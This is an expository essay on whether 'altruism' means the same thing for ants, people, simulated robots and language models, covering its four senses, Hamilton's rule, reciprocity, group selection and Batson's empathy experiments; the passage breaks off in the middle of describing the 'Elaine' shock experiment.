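# Altruism in humans and machines: whether the word means the same, and whether altruism is a biological product or a universal value

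## What altruism means, and why machines raise the question

In everyday speech, altruism is a readiness to give up something of one's own for someone else's good without expecting a return. Biologists, psychologists, philosophers and economists all study it, and each discipline has adapted the word's meaning to its own needs. Researchers in robotics and artificial intelligence now apply the word to machines as well, so it covers cases as different as the following four.

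The Brazilian ant *Forelius pusillus* closes the entrance of its nest at sunset. *Pre-emptive defensive self-sacrifice by ant workers* (Tofilski, Couvillon and colleagues, 2008) found that one to eight workers finish the job from the outside and die as a result. Rather than looking for a way in, these workers spend at least 15 minutes carrying and kicking sand into the hole until it can't be seen, according to the University of Sussex's announcement, *Puzzle of ants' suicide mission to protect the nest* (2008). Choi's *Sacrificial Ants* reports that of 23 ants that stayed outside in the experiments, six were alive the next morning.

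The human case is a student who agrees to suffer pain in place of a stranger. It comes from a psychology laboratory experiment reported in *Is empathic emotion a source of altruistic motivation?* (1981), in which female students watched another student receive electric shocks and then could take the remaining shocks themselves.

The other two cases are artificial. Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011), in *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, simulated small robots that earned points by pushing food items to a wall. Each robot could keep its points or give them to the seven others in its group. The other artificial case is the language model, a computer system that produces text. When Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *What Do LLMs Want?*, asked language models to divide a stated sum between themselves and another party, most of the models split it nearly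 evenly. But Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026), in *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, found that DeepSeek-R1 almost always gave nothing.

A language model continues a text one small unit (a "token") at a time. It computes a probability for each possible next token and picks among the more likely ones. Training shapes those probabilities. Developers run the model over an enormous body of human writing and adjust its billions of internal numerical settings until its predictions fit the writing well. They then usually train it further on human judgements of its answers. One common method gives a score, called a "reward", to answers of the kind people prefer, and adjusts the model to make such answers more probable. The word does not imply that the model enjoys anything. Cook and colleagues give caution, helpfulness and politeness as examples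 of what developers reward in this way, and point out that other tendencies come from the original body of text without anyone having intended them. A prompt is the text that a user or an experimenter feeds in. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) uses one prompt that tells the model it has a partner and instructs it to divide $100 between the two of them, replying with only a whole number.

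Machines raise a question about the word "altruism" because they can have some features of human altruism without the others. When a person helps another, usually someone benefits, the helper gives something up, and the helper wishes to do good, a wish with a long evolutionary history. Because these features usually occur together in people, one word can cover them all. A simulated robot has a kind of heredity, though its offspring are lists of numbers. A language model has no offspring, the $100 it can give away exists only in the prompt, and its habits of giving come from human writing and human approval. Anyone who calls such a system altruistic, or refuses to, has to decide which of these features the word requires.

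### The history of the word

The dispute over selflessness is older than the word "altruism". Hobbes, Mandeville, Butler, Hutcheson and other moralists of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries argued over whether genuine concern for others ever moves people to act, or whether people act only for themselves. An answer seemed essential to designing a political system fit for human beings. The French philosopher Auguste Comte coined the word in the 1850s. According to *Altruism across disciplines* (Clavien and Chapuisat, 2013), he used it for the motivation to act benevolently, in contrast to "egoistic" motives, which aim at the agent's own interests.

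Comte coined the word, but the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science credits Herbert Spencer, the English philosopher of evolution, with popularizing it. Spencer argued that the growth of altruism drove human progress. The word became a fad around 1900 and was largely obsolete by the 1930s. It returned in the late 1960s and 1970s with the work of the biologist W. D. Hamilton, as a technical term about survival and reproduction that had little in common with Spencer's usage.

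### Four senses

Since then the word has gained more meanings, and scholars do not always notice when they switch between them. Clavien and Chapuisat point out that the economists Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher say they define altruism by behaviour and not by psychology, then write of people's "altruistic motives" on the same page. To prevent such slips, Clavien and Chapuisat separate four senses of the word.

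Biologists use "altruism" in a reproductive sense, for behaviour that raises other organisms' fitness and permanently lowers the actor's own. Fitness is roughly the number of offspring that survive to adulthood. Reproductive altruism requires no motive, so even slime moulds, which lack a nervous system, can be altruistic in this sense. Because the loss must be permanent, the definition excludes help that later benefits the helper. Vampire bats that feed hungry neighbours get food back on another night, so their sharing is cooperation and not reproductive altruism.

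The ant passes this test because it forgoes reproduction throughout its life as a worker, of which sealing the nest is the most dramatic part. *Queens stay, workers leave* explains that ant workers typically have no offspring and add to their fitness only indirectly, by increasing the queen's output. A sterile worker that dies outside the nest at dusk therefore loses no children it would otherwise have had. How much the colony loses and gains from the sealing is also uncertain. The researchers suspect that the ants left outside may be old or sick, in which case the colony loses little labour. Nobody knows what the closed entrance keeps out, though the candidates include other ants, parasites, predators and rainwater. The student who takes the shocks fails the test, at least on any ordinary view of the facts, because her pain doesn't affect how many children she or the other woman will have.

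Behavioural altruism is broader. It requires a benefit of any kind to others, some loss to the agent, and no foreseeable way for the agent to recover that loss. Experimental economists usually measure gains and losses in money at the end of the game, whereas biologists count offspring over a lifetime. A gift that looks costly at the end of an experiment may be part of a habit of generosity that wins friends over many years. The ant is behaviourally altruistic, since a dead worker can get nothing in return. So is the student, provided she has no prospect of payment or thanks that would make up for the shocks.

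Psychological altruism concerns the reason for acting. In the sense that matters most for comparing different kinds of agent, it means being moved by the other's welfare as an end in itself and not as a means to one's own benefit. The act does not have to succeed in helping. If a father ruins himself to put his son through law school when the son secretly wants to dance, the mistake does not make his motive less altruistic. Clavien and Chapuisat argue in an earlier article, *Altruism* (2012), that ants cannot form the idea of another's welfare, so it "does not even make sense" to ask whether they are psychological altruists. The question does make sense for the student, but her behaviour alone does not answer it. She may want the other woman's pain to stop, or she may want to stop feeling distressed at the sight of it. The experimenters varied how easily an observer could escape from watching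 in order to tell these motives apart.

Preference altruism is the economists' counterpart. An agent has it if the preferences revealed by its choices give weight to what others receive, whatever the deeper motive. Someone who goes without luxuries and regularly gives the money to charity shows preference altruism, even if she is after a warm glow or a place in Paradise. The student probably qualifies, though a single choice is weak evidence of a steady preference. Clavien and Chapuisat treat this sense as a matter of subjective motivation, which excludes the ant. But an economist who infers preferences from behaviour alone could, in principle, assign them to an ant too. Claims of preference altruism in an unfamiliar kind of agent therefore call for care, since the evidence may be no more than a pattern of outputs.

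Clavien and Chapuisat treat reproductive altruism as a special case of behavioural altruism, and psychological altruism as a special case of preference altruism. All four share the idea of one party helping another. "Helping behaviour" is a useful neutral term for any act that benefits another, whether or not it has a cost or a motive.

### Pure altruism and self-sacrifice

Definitions of psychological altruism differ on whether an altruistic act can have mixed motives. Under Clavien and Chapuisat's strict definition, an action is altruistic only if no self-directed consideration helped to cause it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Altruism* is more lenient. In its example, a driver slows down where children are playing, partly because she cares about them and partly because she fears a charge of reckless driving. Her act is both altruistic and self-interested, and the term "pure"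 altruism is reserved for acts with no self-interested motive. The lenient definition seems better for most purposes, because human motives are usually mixed, and a standard that hardly anyone can be shown to meet would be of little use for understanding how people differ from anything else.

Pure altruism does not require self-sacrifice, though the two are easily confused. A man with a theatre ticket might fall ill and telephone the box office so that someone else can have the seat. He gains nothing, and he loses nothing because he could not have used the ticket anyway. If he is thinking only of the person who will see the play, his act is purely altruistic. Sacrifice also occurs without pure altruism, when people accept real losses for others from mixed motives.

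The ticket example shows that the four senses do not nest neatly. Clavien and Chapuisat include a cost to oneself in their definition of preference altruism but not in their definition of psychological altruism. The sick man therefore counts as a psychological altruist but not as a preference altruist, even though psychological altruism is supposed to be the narrower sense. The simplest fix is to drop the cost from preference altruism and ask only whether the agent's preferences give weight to what others get. A helper who loses nothing can then still be an altruist, but the motive has to be established separately.

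Willingness to sacrifice still matters when we judge someone's character. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who acts only when it is best for himself, but who is often pleased, and partly motivated, by the good his acts do for others. Each of his acts may be altruistic in a weak sense, but none is altruistic in the strong sense, which requires acting despite an expected loss. Most of us would hesitate to call him an altruistic person. Not every decent motive is altruistic, either. A person who returns a borrowed book because she promised to is keeping her word, while a person who gives a friend a book because the friend will enjoy it is acting for the friend's good.

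### Ultimate and proximate explanation

Biologists give two kinds of explanation for why an animal does something. Both can be true of the same behaviour, and neither can replace the other. An ultimate explanation states why the trait evolved, based on how it affected survival and reproduction. A proximate explanation describes the mechanism that produces the behaviour in the individual. For example, soldier ants defend their colony against intruders. The ultimate explanation is that they protect their mother and other relatives, who carry copies of the same genes. (According to Hamilton's rule, a gene for helping spreads when relatedness times benefit exceeds cost.) The proximate explanation is that the soldiers detect intruders by chemical cues and respond to them.

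Reproductive altruism belongs with ultimate explanation, since biologists define it by its effect on fitness. A psychologically altruistic motive is a proximate cause, so findings about one seldom settle questions about the other. A mother may love her children entirely for their own sake, yet caring for them does not make her a reproductive altruist, because fitness consists of raising offspring. Conversely, Hamilton's theory explains the worker bee's reproductive altruism regardless of what, if anything, goes on in the bee's mind.

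Clavien and Chapuisat rightly reject the idea that evolution shows kindness to be selfish. Writers who overlook the distinction tend to draw that conclusion, and even the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science describes altruism in Hamilton's sense as the action of a "rationally-directed selfishness". The "selfish gene" of Richard Dawkins's popular account is a metaphor for how selection works on genes, and it implies nothing about the motives of the animals that carry them. Selection may even have favoured sincere concern as the mechanism, because empathy is an effective way of getting individuals to help in a species with rich emotions and a great deal of cooperation.

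### Three meanings of "universal"

The claim that altruism is a universal value is also ambiguous. A value is universal in occurrence if all or nearly all human societies hold it. It is universal in scope if it extends to everyone who can benefit, without favouring kin or one's own group. It is universal in validity if it gives any rational agent a reason to act, whatever the agent's origin or desires.

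A value can have any one of these properties and lack the others. If every society prized devotion to one's own children, that value would be universal in occurrence but quite narrow in scope. A single monastery might teach its members to help any creature in need, with no preference for their own, and that teaching would be unlimited in scope even if nobody outside the monastery had heard of it. Much ordinary altruism is limited in scope, since people tend to help those to whom they feel attached or grateful, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people sometimes help a stranger simply because the stranger's need is great.

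Validity does not depend on how many people agree. If a sound argument showed that every rational agent has a reason to relieve another's pain, that reason would exist even if everyone ignored it. Conversely, a taste for sweet food could turn up in every society without giving any reason to an agent that does not eat. A valid reason could also favour some recipients over others, since "look after your own children first" might bind every agent that has children.

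These distinctions affect whether we must choose between altruism as a biological product and altruism as a universal value. Selection acting on a whole species could make a value universal in occurrence, so in that sense altruism may be both. Universal scope is harder to explain in purely biological terms, because help that spreads through shared genes favours relatives, so concern for distant strangers needs some further explanation. Validity is a separate question, because a person could accept a complete evolutionary history of human kindness and still ask whether an agent with no such history has any reason to be kind.

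## Evolutionary theory: how natural selection can produce altruism

At first sight, natural selection should eliminate reproductive altruism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* gives the example of a group of vervet monkeys in which some give an alarm call when they see a predator and others stay silent. Calling attracts the predator's attention, so monkeys that stay silent avoid that risk while still hearing the others' warnings, and on average they leave more offspring. If offspring inherit their parents' habits, each generation will contain fewer callers than the last, until none remain.

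Natural selection can eliminate the calls even if they greatly benefit the group. *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation* (Nowak, 2006) shows that helpers die out in any population where everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else, even though a population made up only of helpers would have the highest average fitness. Selection therefore steadily lowers the population's average fitness.

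Yet reproductive altruism is common, even among organisms without brains. When food runs short, single-celled amoebas of the species *Dictyostelium discoideum* gather in their tens of thousands and move together like a slug. About a fifth of them die to form a hard stalk, and the rest climb it and produce spores, as the philosopher Jonathan Birch describes in Serious Science's *The Evolution of Altruism*.

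### Hamilton's rule

Hamilton (1964), in *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. I*, started from parental care, the one kind of sacrifice that biologists already found easy to explain. A gene that makes parents sacrifice for their young can spread because each of the young has a one-in-two chance of carrying it. Hamilton noticed that full siblings are just as closely related. A parent has two copies of each gene and passes one at random to each child, so if one child has received a particular copy, a full sibling has a one-in-two chance of having received it too. Help for siblings should therefore be able to spread in the same way as help for offspring.

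The rule comes from counting copies of a gene. Suppose a gene for helping has a frequency *p* in the population. By helping a relative, a carrier loses *c* offspring and the relative gains *b*. Let *r* be the chance that the relative has inherited the same gene from a shared ancestor. If it hasn't, it carries the gene with probability *p*, like any other member of the population. The relative's chance of being a carrier is therefore *r* + (1 − *r*)*p*. The help adds *b* times that number to the offspring of carriers, and the helper's loss subtracts *c*.

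The population as a whole has also gained *b* − *c* offspring, and carriers would need a share *p* of those just to keep the gene at its old frequency. Subtracting both amounts leaves

*b*[*r* + (1 − *r*)*p*] − *c* − *p*(*b* − *c*) = (1 − *p*)(*rb* − *c*).

Since *p* is less than 1, the result is positive whenever *rb* is greater than *c*, which is Hamilton's rule. (In sexual species an offspring gets only half its genes from each parent, but this halves the gain and the loss equally and so doesn't affect the sign.)

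If an act gives the recipient three extra offspring and leaves the helper with one fewer, helping a full sibling gives 0.5 × 3 − 1 = +0.5, so selection favours the gene for helping. Helping a half-sibling gives 0.25 × 3 − 1 = −0.25, so selection works against it. The two cases differ only in the chance that the benefit reaches another copy of the gene. If one individual in ten carries the gene at the start, for example, a helper's full sibling carries it with probability 0.55, so the sibling's three extra offspring count as 1.65 offspring of carriers, against the 1 that the helper lost. A half-sibling's three extra offspring count as 0.975, which is less than the helper lost.

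The benefit must be more than twice the helper's loss for a full sibling, four times for a half-sibling and eight times for a first cousin. Hamilton remarked that in the world of his model nobody would die for any single person, but everybody would die to save more than two brothers. According to a story that Birch thinks is probably true, the biologist J. B. S. Haldane had earlier done a calculation on the back of an envelope in a London pub and announced that he would jump into a river for two brothers or eight cousins. Those are the break-even numbers, so strictly he would need to save at least three brothers or nine cousins.

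Hamilton called the quantity that selection tends to increase "inclusive fitness". It is an individual's own number of offspring, with the effects of its particular social surroundings removed, plus its effects on others, each multiplied by relatedness. Without the removal, the same offspring would be counted twice. Wild and West (2026), in *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*, work through the case of full siblings who help one another. If we credit an altruist with both the help it gives and the help it gets from equally altruistic siblings, the net benefit seems to be ½*b* + ½*b* − *c*, and altruism seems to spread whenever *b* exceeds *c*. With a benefit *b* of 1.5 and a cost *c* of 1, this faulty sum gives +0.5. The correct sum, ½*b* − *c*, counts only the help given and comes to −0.25.

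Much of what biologists have observed fits the rule. In various bird species, individuals that help to raise others' young are much more likely to help relatives than unrelated pairs, and Japanese macaques tend to defend close kin. *Altruism* (Foster, 2008) describes data on nine species of wasp and the honeybee. When a colony loses its queen, the workers compete to lay eggs, but in species whose workers are closely related, many hold back. While the queen is alive, workers in species with low relatedness, such as the honeybee, find and remove each other's eggs, so a worker has little to gain by laying. Some of the selflessness of insect workers is therefore enforced, and Foster suggests that help which arises purely from enforcement is better seen as an adaptation of the enforcer.

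Haplodiploidy, the unusual genetic system of ants, bees and wasps, is a popular but less secure explanation of sterile workers. Under this system, females share more genes on average with their sisters than with their own offspring, so a female would seem to pass on more of her genes by raising sisters. Biologists disagree about how much this mattered, and haplodiploidy can't be a general requirement, since termites have sterile workers without it.

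### What relatedness measures

*r* measures neither family feeling nor the ability to recognise relatives. A bird that feeds whatever chicks are in its nest will usually be feeding its own, even if it cannot recognise them. Cuckoos exploit this behaviour. Likewise, an animal that helps its neighbours will mostly help relatives if members of its species seldom move far from where they were born. Hamilton expected giving to be most common in such species and unrestrained competition to be most common where animals mix freely.

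Altruism can also evolve between non-relatives. In the 1970s Hamilton replaced the family coefficient with a more general correlation, which measures how much more likely than average the recipient is to carry the gene, for whatever reason. Birch gives the example of Richard Dawkins's imaginary "green beard" gene, which makes its bearers grow a green beard and be altruistic towards anyone else who has one. The gene could spread among unrelated individuals. A less fanciful possibility is a gene that causes altruism and also draws animals to a certain feeding ground, where they would meet others with the same gene.

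The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* describes a simple model that doesn't involve families. Organisms meet once, in pairs. Two altruists get 11 units of fitness each, and two selfish organisms get 5 each. When the types meet, the altruist gets nothing and the selfish organism gets 20. Suppose half the population is altruistic. If pairs form at random, altruists average 5.5 and selfish organisms 12.5, so altruism disappears. If organisms always meet their own type, altruists get 11 and selfish organisms 5, so altruism spreads through the whole population. Altruists have the higher average fitness once an organism's chance of meeting its own type passes about 77 per cent. The result is the same whether the pairs match because relatives live together or because altruists can find each other.

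In practice, kinship remains the most important source of such matching. But relatives who live together compete for the same food and space, which the simple rule leaves out, so some of what one relative gains from an altruist, other relatives lose. In one model with limited mixing, Wild and West found that this competition was strong enough that higher relatedness hindered cooperation. They keep Hamilton's rule by including the competition in the costs and benefits. This is legitimate, but it means that watching one animal feed another is not enough to determine *b* and *c*.

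Birch therefore treats the rule as a framework for organising research, not as a complete explanation. The rule describes one moment in a complicated process, and biologists still have to find out what made *r* or *b* large enough in a given species. The rule does not require living things, so Waibel and colleagues could test it on their simulated robots.

### Reciprocal altruism

Kin selection cannot explain help between unrelated animals or between species. In *The evolution of reciprocal altruism* (1971), Robert Trivers proposed that helping can benefit the helper if the recipient is likely to return the favour. He applied the idea to warning cries in birds, to human beings, and to the small cleaner fish that eat parasites from the mouths of larger fish. If a predator attacks during a cleaning, the large fish sometimes waits for the cleaner to get out before fleeing, although it could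 swallow the cleaner and leave at once. Trivers argued that the large fish benefits from keeping the cleaner alive because it returns to the same one many times.

For this to work, the two parties must be likely enough to meet again. Let *w* be the chance of another meeting after each one. The two will then meet 1/(1 − *w*) times on average. Two animals that help each other every time each gain *b* − *c* per meeting. A cheat that accepts help and gives none gains *b* once, after which its partner stops helping. Helping does better when (*b* − *c*)/(1 − *w*) is greater than *b*, which simplifies to *w* > *c*/*b*, the condition that Nowak states.

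If help gives the recipient 3 and takes 1 from the helper, the chance of meeting again must be more than one in three for helping to do better than cheating. If the chance is one in two, the pair will meet twice on average, and a helper gains 4 while a cheat gains 3. If it is one in five, the helper gains only 2.5, which is less than the cheat gains.

Helping first and then copying the partner's last move is called tit-for-tat. This strategy won two computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod held for repeated games of this kind. However, one accidental refusal sets off a long series of retaliations. After a refusal, a more generous version still helps with a probability of 1 − *c*/*b*, or two times in three in the example above. So selection can favour a degree of forgiveness, though forgiveness here means only a pattern of moves.

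Many biologists deny that any of this is altruism, because the helper's loss isn't permanent. This follows from measuring fitness over a lifetime, as we should. If we measured it over a single day, we would have to call many behaviours altruistic even though they spread because they benefit the animal that performs them. But lifetime fitness is very hard to estimate, and an observer who sees one animal feed another may not know whether the favour will be returned.

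Reciprocity is also well known but rare. Animals must meet repeatedly, recognise each other and be able to withhold help from cheats, and few species meet all these conditions. Vampire bats are the usual example because they live in small groups for a long time and are more likely to feed those that have recently fed them. Foster notes that even among these bats, kinship and benefits to the group may explain some of the sharing.

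### Group selection

Darwin suggested in *The Descent of Man* (1871) that a tribe whose members readily sacrificed themselves for one another would defeat other tribes. The usual objection is what Dawkins called "subversion from within". A single selfish individual in a group of altruists gets all the benefits of the others' sacrifices without making any, so its descendants will gradually take over the group. Individuals reproduce much faster than groups do, so there is plenty of time for this to happen.

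Both effects are real, and an example with two groups of eleven animals shows how they can combine. The first group has ten altruists and one selfish member, and the second has one altruist and ten selfish members. Every animal would have 2 offspring if nobody helped. Each altruist gives up 1 offspring, and its help gives its ten group-mates 3 more in total, divided equally among them.

In the first group, an altruist receives 2.7 from the other nine and loses 1, so it has 3.7 offspring, while the selfish member receives 3 and has 5. In the second group, the altruist loses 1 and receives nothing, so it has 1 offspring, while each selfish member has 2.3. All offspring resemble their parents.

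| | Altruists before | Altruists after |
|---|---|---|
| First group | 10 of 11 (91%) | 37 of 42 (88%) |
| Second group | 1 of 11 (9%) | 1 of 24 (4%) |
| Both together | 11 of 22 (50%) | 38 of 66 (58%) |

Altruists become a smaller share of each group but a larger share of the whole population, because the group with more altruists grows faster. If the same groups persisted, selfish animals would eventually take over both. For altruism to last, new groups have to form, and altruists have to end up together again. In Nowak's model, this happens because a group that grows large enough splits in two, and another group then dies out to make room. If the offspring instead mixed at random in a large population before forming new groups, altruists would have no advantage to make up for what they lose by helping.

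The same example fits Hamilton's rule. An altruist's group-mates are altruists 82 per cent of the time on average, and a selfish animal's group-mates are altruists 18 per cent of the time. The difference, about 0.64, is *r* in the general sense of a correlation. Multiplying it by 3 and subtracting 1 gives 0.91, which is how many more offspring the average altruist has than the average selfish animal (3.45 against 2.55). Explaining the result by the success of the first group gives the same numbers as explaining it by the tendency of altruists to help altruists.

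Many theorists conclude that modern group selection and kin selection are mathematically equivalent in most if not all cases. Foster agrees that the two accounts are compatible, and attributes group selection's bad reputation to biologists who applied it to large groups of unrelated animals, where selection between individuals overwhelms it.

Some of the remaining disagreement is about what to call altruism. Suppose that a prairie dog loses 1 unit of fitness by digging a tunnel, and that ten animals, including the digger, equally share a gain of 12 units. The digger gets 1.2, a net gain of 0.2, while each of the others gets 1.2 and loses nothing. David Sloan Wilson calls such behaviour "weak altruism" and attributes its spread to group selection, since the digger does worse than the rest of its group. His critics answer that the digger does better than if it had not dug, so digging can spread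 through individual advantage alone. By the definition of reproductive altruism we have been using, the critics are right, because digging does not reduce the digger's own number of offspring.

A more heated dispute began in 2010, when Martin Nowak, Corina Tarnita and the entomologist E. O. Wilson published an article in *Nature* that questioned whether inclusive fitness explained much. Woodford (2019), in *Evaluating inclusive fitness*, recalls that Wilson had once been one of the theory's main supporters, and that 137 biologists signed one of the replies. The signatures show how much the theory matters to the field, but they can't settle a mathematical question.

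Later exchanges narrowed the disagreement about biology, but not the one about mathematics. *Relatedness, Conflict, and the Evolution of Eusociality* (Liao, Rong and Queller, 2015) defended the importance of relatedness in the evolution of sterile workers. *Inclusive Fitness Theorizing Invokes Phenomena That Are Not Relevant for the Evolution of Eusociality* (Nowak and Allen, 2015) accused it of distorting the 2010 article and repeated that inclusive fitness was of limited value. *Some Agreement on Kin Selection and Eusociality?* (Queller, Rong and Liao, 2015) took Nowak and Allen to be saying that relatedness matters, but that where it is uniformly high, other factors determine which species evolve sterile workers. It replied that this is obvious from Hamilton's rule, since if *r* is constant, only *b* and *c* can vary. The reply seems to be right on this point, and the 2010 article looks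 less revolutionary than it did at first.

In the newest challenge, Lutz Fromhage and Michael Jennions argue that inclusive fitness leaves out every offspring that an animal owes to others' help. By that count, a termite queen would have zero fitness because she cannot reproduce without workers, and selection would never favour becoming a queen. Wild and West answer that the theory removes only the effects of differences between an individual's surroundings and the population average, so the offspring a queen produces with the normal help of workers still count. A queen who changed places with a related worker would lose all her own offspring and gain only a fraction of their value through the worker's offspring. None of these disputes revives the idea that altruism can evolve when its benefits fall on altruists and non-altruists alike.

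### From behaviour to motive

Everything so far concerns offspring, and it doesn't follow that creatures built by selfish genes must be selfish too. Trivers was tempted to draw that conclusion, and arguably Dawkins was as well.

But "selfish" is only a metaphor when applied to genes, and it fits every gene that natural selection has favoured. The genes for kidneys and eyelashes are "selfish" in this sense, which doesn't make kidneys or eyelashes selfish. Elliott Sober and David Sloan Wilson point out in *Unto Others* (1998) that if behaviour were "really selfish" whenever it evolved through the success of one's genes, we could call behaviour altruistic only if natural selection could not produce it. An ant also can't be selfish in the ordinary sense, just as it can't be psychologically altruistic.

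People can also mistake the evolutionary explanation of reciprocity for the motive behind it. "Delayed self-interest" fairly describes why returning favours evolved, but the person who returns one may be thinking only of a friend in trouble. Reciprocity could work through gratitude and affection.

There is also no general reason to expect selection to produce egoists. Parents who look after their children leave more descendants, and at least two kinds of motive could lead them to do so. A parent might want the child to be well for the child's sake, or she might want only her own comfort and look after the child because its crying distresses her and its smiles please her. Sober and Wilson argue that concern for the child is the more reliable mechanism. The egoistic parent has to believe that helping the child is the way to feel better, and that belief may be missing or false. She may also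 find another way to feel better, such as moving out of earshot, which would not satisfy a parent who wants the child to be well.

This is a good reason to take psychological altruism seriously as a product of evolution, but it isn't proof. Pain is extremely reliable at making animals pull away from fire. Selection could likewise have made a child's distress so painful to a parent, and so hard to forget, that an egoist would seldom fail to help. A parent might also have both egoistic and altruistic motives, so that one can prompt help when the other fails. We need evidence about people, as well as the theory, to tell which motives they have, because selection acts on what the parent does, and egoistic and altruistic motives may lead to the same behaviour in most of the situations our ancestors faced.

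Psychological altruism could also have evolved in more or less selective forms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Evolution of Altruism* describes motives aimed specifically at relatives or at people who return favours. These motives avoid wasting help on outsiders, but they require ways of telling people apart. If our ancestors rarely had the chance to help outsiders, a simple concern for anyone nearby in need would still have benefited mostly relatives and people who returned favours, and it would have evolved more easily.

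### Strangers, kin and outsiders

A general concern of this kind might explain why someone sends money to UNICEF for children in Darfur. The children are not relatives and will never repay the gift, so it does nothing for the donor's genes. On this account, a disposition that was useful in small communities now responds to need anywhere. Dawkins and others call this a "misfiring", by analogy with the taste for fatty food, which was once useful and now often does harm. The word describes the disposition's effect on reproduction and does not imply that the gift was a mistake, any more than contraception is a mistake because it defeats the biological function of sex.

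Altruism can also evolve through reputation. Someone who helps a stranger in public may get help from others who hear about it, which biologists call indirect reciprocity. According to Nowak, indirect reciprocity can support cooperation only if the chance of knowing someone's reputation exceeds *c*/*b*, which is again one in three in our running example. Gossip makes it far easier for people than for other animals to learn each other's reputations. Indirect reciprocity accounts well for donors whose names appear on hospital wings, but less well for anonymous donors, unless they have acquired a habit of generosity that continues when nobody is looking.

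Adoption is also difficult to explain. Couples who raise an unrelated child instead of having their own reduce their fitness and can't expect much in return. This could be another misfiring, this time of parental feeling, as when a small bird feeds a young cuckoo. But adoptive parents know that the child isn't their own, while the bird doesn't know this about the chick. The parents may be acting on values they have thought about and accepted, which need not be biological adaptations. William FitzPatrick, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of the evolution of altruism, allows for either explanation or a mixture of the two. He calls the whole area largely speculative, since a model of how a motive could have evolved is not evidence that it did evolve that way.

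The theory is better supported when it predicts favouritism. Kin selection does not predict kindness to everybody, even though all human beings share nearly all their genes, because *r* measures genetic resemblance above the population's average. For an average member of the population *r* is zero, so helping that person has a cost to the helper but does nothing to raise the frequency of the gene that causes the help.

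Hamilton's model also predicts when animals will harm one another. Selection favours taking from a full sibling if the taker can use at least half of what the sibling loses, and from a half-sibling if it can use at least a quarter. If the two have no special relatedness, any gain to the taker is enough. Outsiders also lose under group selection. In Darwin's version, the generous tribe spreads by defeating its neighbours, and in Nowak's model, one group's success means that another disappears.

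These are predictions about tendencies, and genes do not fix anyone's behaviour. People cooperate with unrelated people on a scale that no other species approaches, and culture plays a large part in this. But the mechanisms that best explain the origin of altruism also explain much of the resistance to making it universal. For example, selection favours parents who would run into a burning house for their own child, but it gives no comparable advantage to parents who would do so for the child next door.

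## Experiments with people: whether human helping is ever selfless

Comparisons between people and machines usually assume that people, at least, sometimes care about another's welfare as an end in itself. Psychological egoism is the thesis that they never do, because every human action ultimately aims at the actor's own benefit. If it were true, human altruism in the psychological sense would not exist, so no machine could fall short of it.

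Egoists accept that people want to help one another, but claim that they want this only as a means to something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* gives the example of someone who wants an espresso, believes that the best place to get one is on Main Street, and therefore wants to go there. Her desire to go to Main Street is instrumental, and it would vanish if she learned that the espresso bar had closed. A chain of instrumental desires must end in a desire for something for its own sake, which philosophers call an ultimate desire. Egoists claim that all ultimate desires are self-interested, so a single ultimate desire for someone else's good would refute egoism.

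### Why everyday examples don't settle the matter

It can be hard to tell whether a helpful act came from a selfless desire. *Psychological Egoism* (May, 2011) retells a story in which Abraham Lincoln was defending egoism to a companion when he stopped to save some piglets from drowning. The companion thought Lincoln had just refuted himself, but Lincoln answered that he had done it for his own sake, because he would have had no peace of mind all day if he had left the old sow to worry.

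A reply like Lincoln's can be given after any good deed, however costly. The psychologists Batson and Shaw (1991), in *Evidence for Altruism*, consider a soldier who dives on a grenade to save his comrades. He may have wanted to escape the guilt of letting them die, or hoped for admiration or a reward in the next life. He may also have misjudged the danger. We can't ask him, and his answer wouldn't settle much, since people can be wrong about their own motives.

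The best-known arguments for egoism are no better. One is that we always act on our own desires and so always seek our own satisfaction. This doesn't follow, because we can want things for other people. If Mother Teresa wanted the sick to recover, their recovery satisfied her desire, but that doesn't mean she was seeking a feeling of satisfaction. Helpers often feel pleased afterwards, but the pleasure may be a result of getting what they wanted rather than their goal. Egoism is also the simpler theory, since it needs only one kind of ultimate motive, but that is a reason to prefer it only if it explains the facts as well as the alternative does, which has to be shown separately.

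Joseph Butler, an eighteenth-century bishop, tried to refute the form of egoism in which people ultimately want only pleasure. He observed that we enjoy eating food more than swallowing a stone because we have an appetite for food, so the pleasure depends on already wanting something other than pleasure. This shows at most that we want things besides pleasure, and an egoist can answer that we want food, or a friend's recovery, only because we expect to feel good when we get it.

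### How an experiment can separate two motives

Batson and Shaw explain their method with a story about two colleagues. One morning Suzie, who loves music, is unusually attentive to Frank, who is wealthy. Frank can't tell whether she likes him or hopes he will take her to a concert. Then Suzie receives two tickets from her father. If she now walks past Frank and invites John, Frank can infer that she was after the concert. Her behaviour that morning fits both explanations, and Frank can tell them apart only when she can reach one goal without the other.

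Daniel Batson and his collaborators applied the same reasoning to helping. If people help only to benefit themselves, they should help less when they can get the same benefit more easily in another way. If they want the other person to be better off, they should keep helping, because the easier alternative does nothing for that person.

Batson's "empathy-altruism hypothesis" is that empathy produces a desire to relieve another person's need as an end in itself. By empathy he means feelings such as sympathy, compassion and tenderness towards someone in trouble. He distinguishes it from personal distress, such as feeling alarmed, anxious or upset at what one sees. Experimenters can increase empathy by making the person in need seem similar to the participants, or by asking participants to imagine how that person feels instead of observing objectively.

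Empathy makes people more helpful. In one experiment, participants focused on one of two problems that a young woman faced, and those who felt empathy were more willing to help her with that problem in particular. But this is consistent with egoism. Empathy may be unpleasant, so that people help in order to stop feeling it, or people may feel it when they expect to be blamed for doing nothing.

### The "Elaine" experiment

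In Batson's most famous test of the first possibility, the participant thought she was watching a fellow student, Elaine, receive electric shocks over closed-circuit television. Elaine was in fact an accomplice, and the broadcast was a recording. After two rounds of shocks, Elaine explained that a childhood trauma had made her unusually sensitive to even mild ones. The assistant then suggested that the participant might take Elaine's place.

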